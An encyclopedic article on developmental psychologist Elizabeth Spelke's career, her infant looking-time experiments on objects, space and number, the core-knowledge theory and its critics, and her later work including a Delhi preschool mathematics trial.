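# Elizabeth Spelke: career, infant research and influence on debates about machine intelligence

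## Training and first infant experiments, 1967–1986

Elizabeth Spelke (born 1949) is an American developmental psychologist at Harvard University who studies what infants perceive and understand before they can speak. Her experiments measure where babies look and for how long. The results are central evidence in the dispute over how much human knowledge depends on inborn systems and how much on experience. AI researchers have since adopted her findings and methods.

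### Radcliffe, Yale and Cornell

Spelke entered Radcliffe College, the women's college attached to Harvard, in 1967 and took a BA in Social Relations in 1971, according to her Harvard University profile. Her degree was in that subject because Harvard taught child psychology outside its psychology department. This reflected an old prejudice among an influential school of psychologists, who held that a science of perception needs observers who can report their own sensations, which babies cannot do. As an undergraduate she did research with Jerome Kagan, a leading child psychologist, according to Journey2Psychology's *Dr. Elizabeth Spelke*. Her thesis on attachment and emotional reactions in babies left her wanting to know what the babies had understood. She then spent a year at Yale (1972–73) and four at Cornell (1973–77), which awarded her PhD in 1978.

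At Cornell, Spelke's main influence was Eleanor Gibson, an experimental psychologist best known for the "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a patterned surface directly beneath one half and the same pattern far below the other, so that one side looks like a drop. In *Eleanor Jack Gibson*, a lecture on Gibson's life, Spelke (2023) reported that rats raised in the dark stepped off on the shallow side as reliably as rats raised in the light. Kittens raised in the dark at first went either way, she said, but over the next week they came to avoid the deep side, even though the glass had held every time they crossed it.

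The nineteenth-century physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz thought nobody could settle where depth perception comes from, because infants cannot be trained to introspect. Gibson avoided this problem by relating patterns of light to what an animal does. Spelke applied the same lesson to looking, one of the few things a baby does well before it can crawl. In her account, infants explore and learn by observing, so their looking reveals both what they are trying to find out and what knowledge guides the search. Gibson's own infant studies relied on looking in this way. She showed babies a surface that moved rigidly in several directions, then alternated a new rigid motion with a squashing one, and the babies looked longer at the squashing.

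Cornell did not give Gibson a full professorship and a laboratory until 1972, and it made her retire in 1975. After that she could advise Spelke only unofficially. The two later disagreed about Spelke's shift from studying what infants perceive to studying what they know about the physical world. Gibson "never approved of the turn I took", Spelke said. Other former Gibson students reopened the disagreement in 2024.

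### What looking can and cannot show

Preferential looking is the simplest of the methods. The experimenter puts two displays side by side. Observers who cannot see the displays watch the baby through peepholes and press a button for each look to the left or right. If a group of babies spends reliably more than half its looking time on one display, the babies can tell the two apart. Equal looking doesn't show that they can't, since babies may see a difference without preferring either display.

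The reason for a preference is harder to establish, and sometimes even its direction varies between studies. Prentice Starkey, Spelke and Rochel Gelman reported in 1983 that infants who heard two or three drumbeats looked longer at a picture with the same number of objects. Moore, Benenson, Reznick and colleagues (1987) ran a similar test on 7-month-olds, who looked longer at the picture whose number of objects didn't match the drumbeats. Either pattern could mean that babies relate the beats to the objects, so a preference is good evidence only if the experimenter predicted its direction beforehand.

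In a habituation experiment, a baby sees one display repeatedly until its looking time falls to a set level, commonly half of what it was on the first three trials. Researchers then show new displays. If looking time recovers for one display but stays low for another, the baby is treating the first as new and the second as more of the same. This lets researchers test what the baby saw in the original display, which they can't do by measuring preference alone. But looking times are noisy, and a baby who reaches the set level after a few unusually short looks will tend to look longer next time whatever appears. Researchers therefore need a second group of babies who have had different prior exposure but take the same test.

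Violation-of-expectation experiments compare how long infants look at an event that fits some rule about the world and one that breaks it. Researchers count longer looking at the second as evidence that infants hold the expectation, provided there are "appropriate controls" (Baillargeon, Li and colleagues, 2009, *An Account of Infants' Physical Reasoning*). The controls matter because an impossible event nearly always differs from a possible one in some plainer way too, such as having more movement or looking more like what the baby has just been watching, and researchers cannot tell surprise from simple interest by looking time alone.

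### Two films and one soundtrack

Spelke's first infant experiments tested whether babies perceive a sight and a sound as one event. Many philosophers and psychologists, including Jean Piaget, thought that infants begin with unconnected sensations in each sense and must learn to join them. The psychologists Eleanor Gibson and her husband James thought instead that the eye and ear can pick up the same pattern, such as a rhythm, and that anyone who detects the pattern perceives a single event without having to learn the link.

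In the first study, published in 1976, 4-month-olds saw two films side by side, a game of peekaboo and a sequence on toy percussion instruments, while a loudspeaker between them played the soundtrack to one of them. The babies looked longer at the film that matched the sound. A follow-up showed that only the percussion film produced the effect. An obvious alternative explanation was that 4-month-olds have already learned what sort of noise hands and instruments make.

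Spelke (1979) removed that possibility in *Perceiving Bimodally Specified Events in Infancy* by inventing events no baby could have encountered. A toy kangaroo and a toy donkey, lifted on strings and dropped on a lawn, landed with a thump or a gong. Three groups of 16 infants, all about 4 months old, watched both animals while one sound played. In the first group, each sound matched one animal's tempo and coincided with its landings. In the second, the sound matched the tempo but was out of step with the picture. In the third, both animals bounced at the same rate, so only the exact timing of the landings linked a sound to its animal.

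Total looking time was a poor measure. During 100 seconds of each soundtrack, babies gave the matching film 54.5% of their looking in the first group, 50.4% in the second and 56.6% in the third, and only the last figure was reliably above half. A second test, which recorded where babies looked first, worked better. Spelke flashed a light between the films to centre the baby's gaze, then played five seconds of one sound. Babies in every group looked first at the matching animal more often, on an average of 4.4 trials against 3.5 in the first group, 5.0 against 3.5 in the second and 4.1 against 3.1 in the third. Of the 48 babies, 31 looked first at the matching animal more often and 12 at the other.

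These effects were modest and reached significance on one-tailed tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction. The second group's result matters most theoretically, because in that group a thump was as likely to coincide with the wrong animal's landing as with the right one's. Babies could not have paired individual sounds with individual impacts, so they had to pick up the rate. Spelke conceded that the other two groups' results would also fit a theory of learning by association.

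The weak preferences later drew criticism. Spelke (1994), in *Preferential looking and intermodal perception in infancy*, replied that the critic David Lewkowicz's own data agreed closely with the 1979 results if one considered the two tests separately. Alberga (1994) then tested 90 infants aged 2½, 4 and 6 months with moving shapes and found no sign of matching in the youngest, while 4-month-olds did match film to sound in the second block of trials. Infants can therefore match film to sound at 4 months but may well be unable to at 2½ months, at least with displays of this kind. The 1979 paper had left open whether infants start out able to detect the shared pattern or acquire that skill in their first months.

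### The rod behind the block

Spelke moved to the University of Pennsylvania as an assistant professor in 1977 and became an associate professor with tenure in 1981. Her colleagues there included Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel, who worked on number, and the language researchers Lila and Henry Gleitman. At Penn, Spelke turned from sounds to objects. Most objects are partly hidden by others, yet adults see a cat behind a fence as one cat rather than as separate pieces. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, Kellman and Spelke (1983) asked whether 4-month-olds do the same. Philip Kellman submitted part of the work as his PhD thesis at Penn.

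The basic display was a black rod, 53 cm long, that slid from side to side behind a wooden block. Its ends showed above and below the block, but its middle never came into view. Sixteen babies watched this until their looking time had dropped by half. The experimenters then took the block away and alternated between showing a complete rod and showing two short rods with a 10 cm gap where the block had been. Both displays moved as the original rod had.

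Neither test display looks like the original, because both lack the block. If anything, the gapped rod is closer to what had reached the baby's eye, which was two separate black segments. A baby who had perceived only segments should therefore find the gapped rod familiar and the complete rod new, while a baby who had perceived one rod passing behind a block should show the reverse.

The babies showed the reverse. Compared with their last look at the original display, they looked 32.2 seconds longer at the gapped rod and only 0.6 seconds longer at the complete one. To check whether babies simply like gaps, the researchers showed 16 others a display in which the top piece moved and the bottom piece stood still, followed by the same two tests. Their looking time rose by about eight seconds for each. The preference for the gap thus depended on having watched the two ends move together. It appeared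 clearly on the first pair of test trials and then faded.

The babies might have seen the ends of the rod as connected because they shared a colour, lined up or moved together. To find out which of these cues the babies were using, Kellman and Spelke varied them in turn, with 16 babies in each condition.

| What babies watched first | Extra looking at connected object (seconds) | Extra looking at object with gap (seconds) |
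|---|---|---|
| Rod moves, block still | 0.6 | 32.2 |
| Nothing moves | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Rod and block move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Block moves, rod still | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod end and mismatched red shape move together, block still | 5.4 | 19.6 |

With a stationary rod the babies had no preference, and they had none with a stationary triangle either, though it is a simple, regular figure. Control groups who had seen a whole or a broken rod in full view did distinguish the test displays, so the babies could see the gap. In a further experiment the gap was wider than the block, which changed the parts of the rod the babies had seen, and they noticed the change. The most natural reading is that babies saw the stationary rod continue in some indefinite way behind the block, without perceiving its visible parts as either joined or separate. The most striking result is in the last row of the table.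 Babies treated a black rod above the block and a speckled red polygon below it, out of line with each other, as one object if the two moved together. Ten Penn students who rated the same displays were much less sure that these were one object.

Kellman and Spelke argued that the results counted against two theories. The Gestalt psychologists had held that perception favours the simplest arrangement, but simplicity of shape and colour did not help these infants. The results were also hard to square with Piaget's view that children construct objects by acting on them, because 4-month-olds can barely reach. Kellman and Spelke proposed instead that infants have an unlearned conception of objects as things that hold together and move as units.

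The case against Piaget's mechanism is good, but the case for calling the ability "unlearned" is weaker, because a 4-month-old has had a great deal of time to watch things move. Work that came soon after refined the finding but did not address this problem. Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986), in *Infant Perception of Object Unity from Translatory Motion in Depth*, obtained the effect with rods that moved up and down or towards and away from the baby. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) showed that the rod itself had to move, and that a shift of its image in the eye was not enough. Further support came from a 1985 study by Claes von Hofsten and Spelke, summarised in Spelke, von Hofsten and Kestenbaum (1989), which measured reaching instead of looking time. In that study, 5½-month-olds tended to reach for two touching objects as a single unit when the objects were still or moved together, and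 for the nearer one alone when they moved separately.

Alan Slater and colleagues tested newborns in 1990. After watching the moving rod, the newborns looked longer at the complete rod, the opposite of what 4-month-olds do. By the original experiment's reasoning, they had seen two pieces. If that is right, infants begin to see hidden connections during the first months, which would be evidence against an unlearned conception of objects.

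One reply is that newborns may have the rule but lack the eyesight to apply it. Scott Johnson and Richard Aslin found in 1995 that 2-month-olds responded like 4-month-olds when a smaller block left more of the rod in view. In 2006 Eloisa Valenza and colleagues tested newborns with stroboscopic motion, in which the rod jumps from place to place instead of gliding smoothly. These newborns looked longer at the broken rod, which is strong evidence that infants do not need months of experience to join the pieces. Slater's result still stands, though, and it remains unclear what kind of ability this is. In *Perception of Object Persistence*, Bremner, Slater and Johnson contrast a perceptual account with the idea that infants reason from innate knowledge, and the rod experiments do not rule out either.

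The claim that only motion matters also needs qualifying. Johnson and Aslin reported in 1996 that 4-month-olds stopped treating moving rod pieces as clearly connected when the pieces were out of line, which is hard to reconcile with the red polygon result. In *The Role of Good Form in Young Infants' Perception* (2000), Johnson, Bremner and colleagues tested whether the overall shape of a moving object also helps infants of that age.

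### The drawbridge

The rod was always partly visible. A harder question is whether babies think an object still exists when it is completely hidden. Piaget had observed that babies younger than about 9 months will not lift a cloth to get a toy they have just seen covered, and he concluded that for them a hidden object stops existing. But lifting a cloth to grasp a toy takes a two-step plan, and young babies are bad at such plans. Renée Baillargeon, who had taken a PhD at Penn and moved to the University of Illinois, worked with Spelke on a test that required no planning.

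In Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, 21 Philadelphia babies with an average age of 5 months and 12 days first watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. Once they had habituated, a yellow box with red stars appeared behind the screen. In the possible event the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event it swung through the full 180 degrees, straight through the space where the box stood, and then returned to reveal the box unharmed. (A one-way mirror and a second, identical stage without a box produced the illusion.)

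The babies had already been habituated to the 180-degree swing. If the box ceased to exist for them once it was out of sight, they should have looked longer at the possible event, because its 120-degree swing was new. Instead, they looked longer at the impossible event, which repeated the familiar swing, on all three pairs of trials (p = 0.0004). Baillargeon and colleagues concluded that 5-month-olds know that a hidden box is still there and that one solid object cannot pass through another.

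Baillargeon and colleagues anticipated the main objection, that a bigger swing may just be more fun to watch. They tested 22 more babies with the box to one side, out of the screen's path, so that neither swing was impossible. These babies had no overall preference (p = 0.42), though those who saw the 180-degree swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. Baillargeon and colleagues analysed these babies separately from the original group and reported no direct test of the difference between the two groups, which the argument needs. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (1987), Baillargeon repeated the main result with babies of 4½ months and, among those who habituated quickly, 3½ months.

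Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer pressed the objection in 1999. They dropped the habituation phase, and babies still looked longer at the impossible 180-degree swing. They then removed the box, so that nothing blocked the screen, and babies still looked longer at the 180-degree swing by about the same amount. The researchers attributed this to a simple preference for more motion. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) re-examined the original experiment, by then a standard citation for the abilities of young infants, and argued that the familiarity or novelty of each display could explain how long babies looked.

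The defence of the drawbridge experiment is that Rivera and colleagues left out the habituation phase. That phase is meant to use up babies' interest in the 180-degree swing, and the 1985 control group suggests that it largely did. A preference among babies who were not habituated shows that the bias exists, but not that it survived in the original experiment. Replying to Bogartz and others in 2000, Baillargeon similarly argued that babies who have not fully habituated often still prefer what is familiar, which in this design is the impossible swing. This is a fair answer, but it also shows how much the result depends on habituating each baby to the right degree. On its own, the drawbridge experiment is suggestive evidence that 5-month-olds keep track of hidden objects. Stronger evidence has to come from experiments in which the impossible event does not also contain more motion.

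Spelke and Roberta Kestenbaum had already begun to test whether infants expect an object to follow a continuous path when it passes out of sight. The drawbridge paper ends by proposing that researchers study what babies know about how objects move, rather than ask whether they believe in permanent objects. Spelke continued this research at Cornell, where she returned as a full professor in 1986.

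## Cornell and MIT, 1986–2001: from object perception to core knowledge

Spelke stayed at Cornell until 1996 and then taught in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences until 2001, according to her Harvard University profile. Between 1986 and 2001, she developed her separate findings about what babies see and expect into a theory of the mind, which she called core knowledge.

### Rules for finding objects

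Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, tried to state the rules by which babies had joined up the moving rod. In her account, a baby's visual system first works out how surfaces lie and move in three dimensions. It then divides the surfaces into objects by four principles:

- Cohesion: two points lie on the same object only if an unbroken path of surface joins them. Surfaces with a gap between them, or that slide past each other, therefore belong to different objects.
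- Boundedness: two points lie on different objects only if no unbroken path joins them. Surfaces that touch and don't move separately therefore belong to one object.
- Rigidity: babies see things as keeping their shape while they move, if the scene allows it. Two parts that move in different ways therefore look like two objects, not one that bends.
- No action at a distance: babies see separated objects as moving independently, if the scene allows it. Two parts that move together therefore look connected, unless a gap between them is visible.

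The last principle accounts for the moving rod. The first two imply two more rules. The points on an object must stay connected while the baby watches, so an object cannot vanish in one place and turn up in another (continuity). And if people represent only one surface at any location, two objects cannot occupy the same place at once (solidity). These rules describe how objects behave as much as how people see them, and Spelke suggested that babies use the same principles to see objects and to work out what hidden ones will do.

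Some of the evidence came from touch. Arlette Streri and Spelke gave 4-month-olds a ring to hold in each hand, under a cloth that hid the rings. For some babies the rings moved independently, and for others a rigid link made them move together. Babies who had felt independent rings then looked longer at a display of connected rings, and babies who had felt linked rings looked longer at separate ones. Differences in the rings' shape, weight and texture had no effect, much as colour had made no difference in the work with the rod.

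The evidence was less even for objects that go out of sight. Spelke and Roberta Kestenbaum showed 4-month-olds an object that went behind one screen and, after a pause, came out from behind another without crossing the space between. When the screens were removed, these babies looked longer at one object than at two, as if they had taken the event to involve two. Babies who saw the object cross the gap tended to do the opposite, but in a repeat of the experiment their preference did not differ from that of babies who had seen neither event. The evidence that babies infer two objects from a broken path is therefore stronger than the evidence that they infer one from an unbroken path.

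Spelke acknowledged that the four principles leave a lot out. A horse and its rider would count as one object under them, and 3-month-olds do treat two touching objects of different colours and shapes as one thing. Babies start to use cues such as aligned edges later, at about 7 months in one set of experiments. Spelke argued that they can learn such cues only because they can already pick out some objects and notice that these tend to have smooth edges and even colouring. The first principles determine which things a baby learns about, so learning will tend to reinforce them. This is a good argument that babies need some way of picking out objects before they can learn about them, but it doesn't show that they have to use these four principles or that the principles are inborn.

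### Balls behind a screen

In *Origins of knowledge*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues (1992) avoided the extra motion that had been a problem in the drawbridge experiment by hiding the critical part of the event. In one experiment, 4-month-olds repeatedly saw a ball drop behind a screen, which then rose to show the ball on the floor of the stage. The experimenters then added a shelf above the floor and dropped the ball again, and the screen rose to show it either on the shelf or on the floor beneath. The babies looked longer when the ball was on the floor, which was its familiar place but one it could only have reached by passing through the shelf. Infants of 2½ months responded in the same way to a ball that rolled towards a barrier.

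The team ran a similar test for gravity. The ball first landed on a raised surface, which the experimenters then took away. When the screen rose, the ball was either on the floor or hanging in mid-air at its old height. Four-month-olds did not look longer at the hanging ball. They also showed no sign of expecting inertia, the tendency of a moving object to keep moving in a straight line at a steady speed.

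Later studies found that infants develop these expectations months after the others. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found that 6- and 10-month-olds expected a hidden object to follow a connected, unobstructed path, but 4- and 6-month-olds did not seem to expect a smooth one. According to a profile in Scientific American, infants grasp inertia at 8 months. In *Infants' Sensitivity to Effects of Gravity on Visible Object Motion*, Kim and Spelke (1992) found that infants were sensitive to gravity at 7 months but not at 5 when they could see an object's whole motion on a slope.

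This uneven pattern was central to Spelke's argument. Babies see things fall all day long, so if they learned physics by noticing what usually happens, they should grasp gravity as early as solidity. Continuity and solidity are also the parts of everyday physics that adults believe most firmly, while they often make mistakes about gravity and inertia. Spelke and her colleagues concluded in 1992 that infants start with a core of correct beliefs, which development adds to without replacing. In *Initial knowledge*, Spelke (1994) regrouped the principles as cohesion, continuity and contact.

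The pattern has another explanation, though. A baby who simply tracked regularities would also learn continuity and solidity first, because they have practically no exceptions in a baby's world, while a hand or a table often keeps objects from falling. The results show that babies have early expectations about hidden objects, but not where those expectations come from. AI researchers later turned these expectations into tests for machines.

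### Lost in a rectangular room

Linda Hermer, a student at Cornell, and Spelke extended the idea of a specialised early system from objects to places. They built on a 1986 experiment in which Ken Cheng let rats find food in one corner of a rectangular box, disoriented them and put them back. A rectangle looks the same after a half-turn, so diagonally opposite corners match, with the long wall on the same side in each. The rats searched both the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, even though patterns and strong smells distinguished the two.

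Hermer and Spelke (1994) reported the human version in *A geometric process for spatial reorientation in young children* and gave a longer account in *Modularity and development* (1996). The room was about 1.9 by 1.2 metres, with white fabric walls and identical red panels in the corners. A parent hid a toy behind one panel, picked up the child, covered the child's eyes and made at least four full turns. The child then looked for the toy. In a second condition, bright blue fabric covered one short wall, which distinguished the correct corner from the matching corner diagonally opposite. Sixteen children aged 18 to 24 months took part, as did sixteen students, who turned themselves around and looked for a bunch of keys. The table gives the number of first searches at each corner over the first three trials.

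| Group and room | Correct corner | Its diagonal twin | Other two corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, all white | 26 | 21 | 1 |
| Adults, one blue wall | 46 | 2 | 0 |
| Toddlers, all white | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| Toddlers, one blue wall | 15 | 25 | 8 |

The toddlers remembered the shape of the room, even though one pair of walls was only about one and a half times as long as the other. The blue wall didn't help them, and neither did a toy truck and a toy bear that other children had just played with. In *Mechanisms of reorientation and object localization by children*, Wang, Hermer-Vazquez and Spelke (1999) found that a coloured wall didn't help in a square room either, even after the children had become familiar with it.

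Hermer and Spelke concluded that toddlers and rats share a "module" for getting their bearings, a mental process that handles one kind of information and is closed to everything else. Such a process makes sense outdoors, where snow and plant growth change how a place looks but seldom its overall shape. Adults seem to have the process too, without knowing it. When the experimenters asked 12 of the students how they had chosen a corner, all 12 mentioned the blue wall, but only one mentioned the shape of the white room unprompted. Many thought they had been guessing in the white room.

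### Language as a connector

If adults have the same module as toddlers, something else must let them use the wall. Linda Hermer (publishing as Hermer-Vazquez), Spelke and Katsnelson proposed in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition* (1999) that language does this. A language has words for colours and directions, and its grammar can combine them whatever they refer to. The phrase "left of the blue wall" therefore combines information that the separate systems do not.

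To test this, the researchers had 16 students repeat a recording of newspaper articles, word by word, while they did the blue-wall task. The students still kept to the two corners with the right shape, but no longer used the wall to choose between them. When they stopped talking, they used it again. In another experiment, students who tapped back a clapped rhythm instead of repeating speech still used the wall. Further tests showed that people who were repeating speech could notice and remember the wall's colour, but they failed to combine it with the room's shape.

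The rhythm task could show that language, rather than distraction in general, was the problem only if tapping was as demanding as talking. The team tested this by comparing how much each slowed a visual search on a computer. The rhythm task was slightly harder, but only five students did each version, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. In earlier work by Hermer-Vazquez, the 5- to 7-year-olds who succeeded with a coloured wall tended to be those who spontaneously used "left" and "right" in descriptions. Non-verbal IQ and vocabulary size did not predict success. This also fits the proposal, though both skills could depend on something else that matures at the same age.

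Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe reran the adult experiment in 2008. They got the original result when people did not know what to remember, but not when the instructions were explicit. A spatial secondary task impaired performance at least as much as a verbal one. These findings count heavily against the idea that adults need language to combine the two cues. Hermer and Spelke themselves noted that disoriented chicks can use both shape and landmarks, which also counts heavily against it.

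Room size also mattered. Learmonth, Nadel and Newcombe (2002), in *Children's Use of Landmarks*, tested young children in two rooms and found that they used the coloured wall in the larger one. In *Why size counts*, Jones, Learmonth and colleagues (2008) traced the effect to the small room, where children could hardly move about and the wall was very close. These researchers preferred an "adaptive combination" theory, in which children weigh every available cue by how reliable it has been. Under this theory, children need neither an isolated mental module nor language to combine that module's information with other cues.

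Spelke replied that finding a toy and working out which way you are facing are different tasks. A child who remembers that the toy was by the blue wall can head for the blue wall while still lost. In *A modular geometric mechanism for reorientation in children*, Lee and Spelke (2010) tested the rival theories in seven experiments with objects in a round enclosure. They varied the objects' size, their distance from the wall and whether they were flat or solid, and concluded that children reorient by the shape of the surrounding surfaces and use other things only as beacons. This explains why children do better when the toy is right next to the coloured wall. It fits less well with evidence that toddlers can reorient by wall colours when the task doesn't favour using shape. In 2020, the overview *Getting Our Bearings* still listed several theories competing to explain hundreds of findings.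 Room shape clearly has a special role in early navigation, but the claim that toddlers cannot use anything else has not held up.

### Two systems for number

Spelke worked out the theory in most detail for number. Number is hard to study because sixteen dots differ from eight in other ways too. If the dots are the same size, sixteen cover more of the screen, and if they have the same spacing, they also spread over a larger area.

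Fei Xu and Spelke dealt with this in an experiment published in 2000. They showed 6-month-olds a series of pictures that all had 8 dots, or all had 16, in changing sizes and positions. The 8-dot and 16-dot series matched in overall picture size, brightness and total dot area. The 8-dot and 16-dot test pictures that followed matched in dot size and density instead. A baby tracking any of these properties rather than number would have looked equally at the two test pictures. The babies looked longer at the one with the new number of dots.

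The babies also told 16 dots from 32, but not 8 from 12 or 16 from 24. Their success depended on the ratio between the two numbers, and they succeeded at two to one but failed at three to two. Jennifer Lipton and Spelke found the same limits with sequences of sounds, where 6-month-olds distinguished 8 sounds from 16 but not from 12.

Infants respond differently to small numbers. Karen Wynn had shown in 1992 that when 5-month-olds see two toys go behind a screen, one after the other, they look longer if the screen drops to reveal only one. In a later study by Lisa Feigenson and colleagues, infants of 10 and 12 months crawled towards a box with three cookies rather than one with two, but showed no preference for eight over four. When Xu and Spelke applied their strict controls, 6-month-olds failed to distinguish one dot from two, a result that Spelke admitted had surprised her group. If infants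 relied on a single system that judged ratios, they should distinguish one from two as easily as eight from sixteen. Spelke therefore proposed two systems, one that tracks up to about three individual objects and one that estimates the size of a set.

Neither system can represent exactly seven. Spelke suggested that children gain this ability by learning to count. Two-year-olds who can recite the number words will hand over one fish when asked for one, and a random handful when asked for two or more. They learn what "two" means about nine months later and "three" about three months after that, then grasp the whole system fairly suddenly. On Spelke's account, to understand "two" a child must think of a set that is also an object and another object, which takes both systems at once. She thought number words join the two systems much as spatial phrases join colour and shape.

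Spelke and the French neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene looked for traces of this in adults. In a study published in 1999, they scanned people's brains during two kinds of addition. In the exact task, people chose between the right answer and a near miss, such as 7 or 5 for 3 + 4. In the approximate task, they chose the closer of two wrong answers, such as 8 or 2. Approximation produced more activity in the parietal lobes on both sides, in areas linked to a sense of quantity. Exact addition produced more activity in a left frontal area usually active when people recall verbal facts.

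Experiments with bilinguals supported the same conclusion. In one, Spanish-English bilinguals learned a story in each language and then answered questions in both. They recalled large exact numbers, such as nine treasure chests, faster and more accurately in the language in which they had learned them. For small numbers, rough quantities and facts without numbers, the language made no difference. Adults evidently store exact numbers partly as words, but this doesn't show that they need words to have the idea of an exact number, since most people learned their sums by reciting them.

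### The theory in 2000

Spelke brought these strands together in *Core knowledge*, a lecture she gave in August 2000 on receiving an award from the American Psychological Association. Spelke (2000) described core knowledge systems as mechanisms for representing particular kinds of things that matter for survival. The four she named represent objects and their motions, people and their actions, places and their geometry, and number. (Later versions have six.) Each system covers only its own kind of thing, serves a limited set of purposes and works largely independently of the others. Many other animals have very similar systems, which Spelke took as a sign of a long evolutionary history.

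She argued that the systems persist into adulthood. Adults can follow about four moving circles among identical others, even when they pass behind something, but not when the circles shrink to nothing and reappear. Adults can also follow circles that change colour or shape out of sight, although no adult believes that ordinary objects behave this way. Infants show the same strengths and weaknesses. Spelke inferred that adults still use a core system that works independently of their conscious beliefs.

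In this theory, people also develop new abilities by combining the systems. Rats and toddlers can represent where a wall is and what colour it is, but on this account only older humans can combine the two at will. Spelke thought tool use might similarly come from combining what infants know about objects with what they know about people's goals. The work on number supports the idea that combining systems produces new abilities, but its extension to tools was a suggestion with little direct evidence at the time.

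### How much can looking show?

These conclusions depend on what researchers may infer from a baby's gaze. In 1998 Marshall Haith attacked what he called "rich interpretation" in a paper titled *Who put the cog in infant cognition?* He objected that researchers used a measure designed for perception but described the results as thought, saying that babies "reason", "believe" and "infer". A baby might look longer at an impossible event because the event clashes with a fading sensory trace of what came before. Haith wanted researchers to rule out such explanations first, and to think in terms of partial abilities that grow instead of asking whether infants have a concept or lack it.

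Spelke replied in the same journal with *Nativism, empiricism, and the origins of knowledge*. Nativism is the view that knowledge depends on specialised inborn systems, and empiricism is the view that general learning builds it from experience. Spelke argued that the dispute between them is scientific and that experiments can decide it case by case. On this view, a perceptual explanation must also predict what babies will do and should not be accepted by default.

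If babies in the falling-ball experiment had simply been responding to novelty, they would have looked longer at the ball on the shelf, which was in a new position. They did the opposite. Search studies provide further evidence, because infants who see two objects go into a box and get only one back keep searching for the second. But these infants were 8 to 12 months old, so the search studies cannot confirm what a 4-month-old knows.

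Findings from toddlers are a more awkward problem for Spelke. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000) gave 2-year-olds search tasks based on the falling ball, and the children showed no knowledge of solidity. It would be odd for a child to know at 4 months that a ball cannot pass through a shelf and to have forgotten it by 2 years. The usual defence is that searching requires a child to predict where the ball will be and act on that prediction, while looking requires only that something seem wrong afterwards. That may well be right, but if so, the infants have much less than what people ordinarily call knowledge.

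Jerome Kagan, who had supervised Spelke's undergraduate research, made much the same complaint in 2008. He thought changes in looking time were too little evidence to credit infants with parts of older children's ideas of number or physical impossibility. He proposed that psychologists use separate terms for what infants do, even when it resembles a later ability.

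## Harvard since 2001: research, book, honors and present role

Spelke joined Harvard's psychology department in 2001 and has held its Marshall L. Berkman chair since 2005, according to Harvard University. One of her closest colleagues there is Susan Carey, who studies how children acquire new concepts. At Harvard, Spelke worked more on what infants understand about people. She also began running trials in preschools, which could show whether early abilities affect later learning.

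### The debate with Steven Pinker

In January 2005 Harvard's president, Lawrence Summers, suggested that differences in aptitude might partly explain why so few women held senior posts in science. That April, Spelke publicly debated the question with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who had been her colleague at MIT. Pinker accepted that men and women are equally intelligent on average and that discrimination exists. But he argued that the sexes differ somewhat in their interests and in particular abilities, that men vary more than women, and that biology accounts for part of this. His evidence included men's advantage at mentally rotating shapes and the fact that boys outnumber girls among the very top scorers on mathematics tests.

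Spelke replied that boys start with no advantage. She argued that infant boys and girls are equally interested in objects and do equally well in experiments on objects, space and number. Among adults, each sex does better on some tasks, and women earn grades as good as men's in university mathematics courses. She attributed the gap to social forces, citing experiments in which people rated the same academic CV differently depending on whether it had a man's or a woman's name.

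Spelke's infant studies are good evidence against the idea that boys are born better equipped for mathematics. Much of Pinker's case concerned adults' interests and the extremes of ability, and her evidence has little bearing on these because infant studies compare the averages of small groups. The test scores Pinker cited came from people who had already been treated as boys or girls for years, so they could not show how much of the difference between the sexes was biological.

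### What effort reveals about a goal

In 2017 Shari Liu, then Spelke's doctoral student, worked with Spelke, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum to test whether 10-month-olds judge how much a person wants something by the effort the person will make to get it. For example, a person who climbs a high wall to reach one thing, but won't climb it for another, presumably wants the first thing more.

The babies watched animations in which a character moved towards two targets. It jumped a low barrier to reach one target but refused a medium one. For the other target, it jumped the medium barrier and refused only a high one. The barriers then disappeared, and the character, standing between the targets, went to one of them. Babies looked longer when it chose the target for which it had made less effort. The character had reached both targets equally often, so the babies could not have been relying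 on that. The result held when the researchers replaced the barriers with ramps of different steepness and then with gaps of different widths. Infants thus seem to judge how much people value a goal by how hard they will work for it, according to Harvard Magazine's *The building blocks of how babies reason*.

Because the obstacles changed from barriers to ramps and gaps, the babies were probably not responding to height or any other single visual feature. It is harder to rule out that they linked one target with more vigorous movement and expected the character to keep going there.

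### From the laboratory to preschools

If core knowledge is the foundation of school mathematics, exercising it before children start school should help them learn mathematics there. Spelke tested this with the MIT economist Esther Duflo. *Cognitive science in the field* (Dillon, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) reported a randomised trial with 1,540 children, aged 4.9 years on average, in 214 Delhi preschools. The education charity Pratham ran about 300 preschools in the city's low-income neighbourhoods at the time, according to J-PAL, a poverty research centre Duflo co-founded.

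The researchers randomly assigned preschools to three groups of about 70 preschools each. In the first group, children played maths games in three one-hour sessions a week for four months. They compared and added large sets of dots by eye, moved along a board by the number of shapes on a card, picked the odd one out in a set of shapes, and used a small map to find a spot on a mat. Children in the second group played games with the same rules, but about facial expressions and where people were looking. The third group kept to Pratham's usual curriculum. The social games let the researchers separate the effect of the mathematics from the effect of playing games with an attentive adult.

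The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the maths-games group was ahead of children who had only the usual curriculum. The intuitive tests used dots and shapes, while the symbolic tests used number words, numerals and the names of shapes.

| Time after the games ended | Intuitive mathematics | Symbolic mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 months | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 6–9 months | 0.29 | No reliable gain |
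| 12–15 months | 0.32 | No reliable gain |

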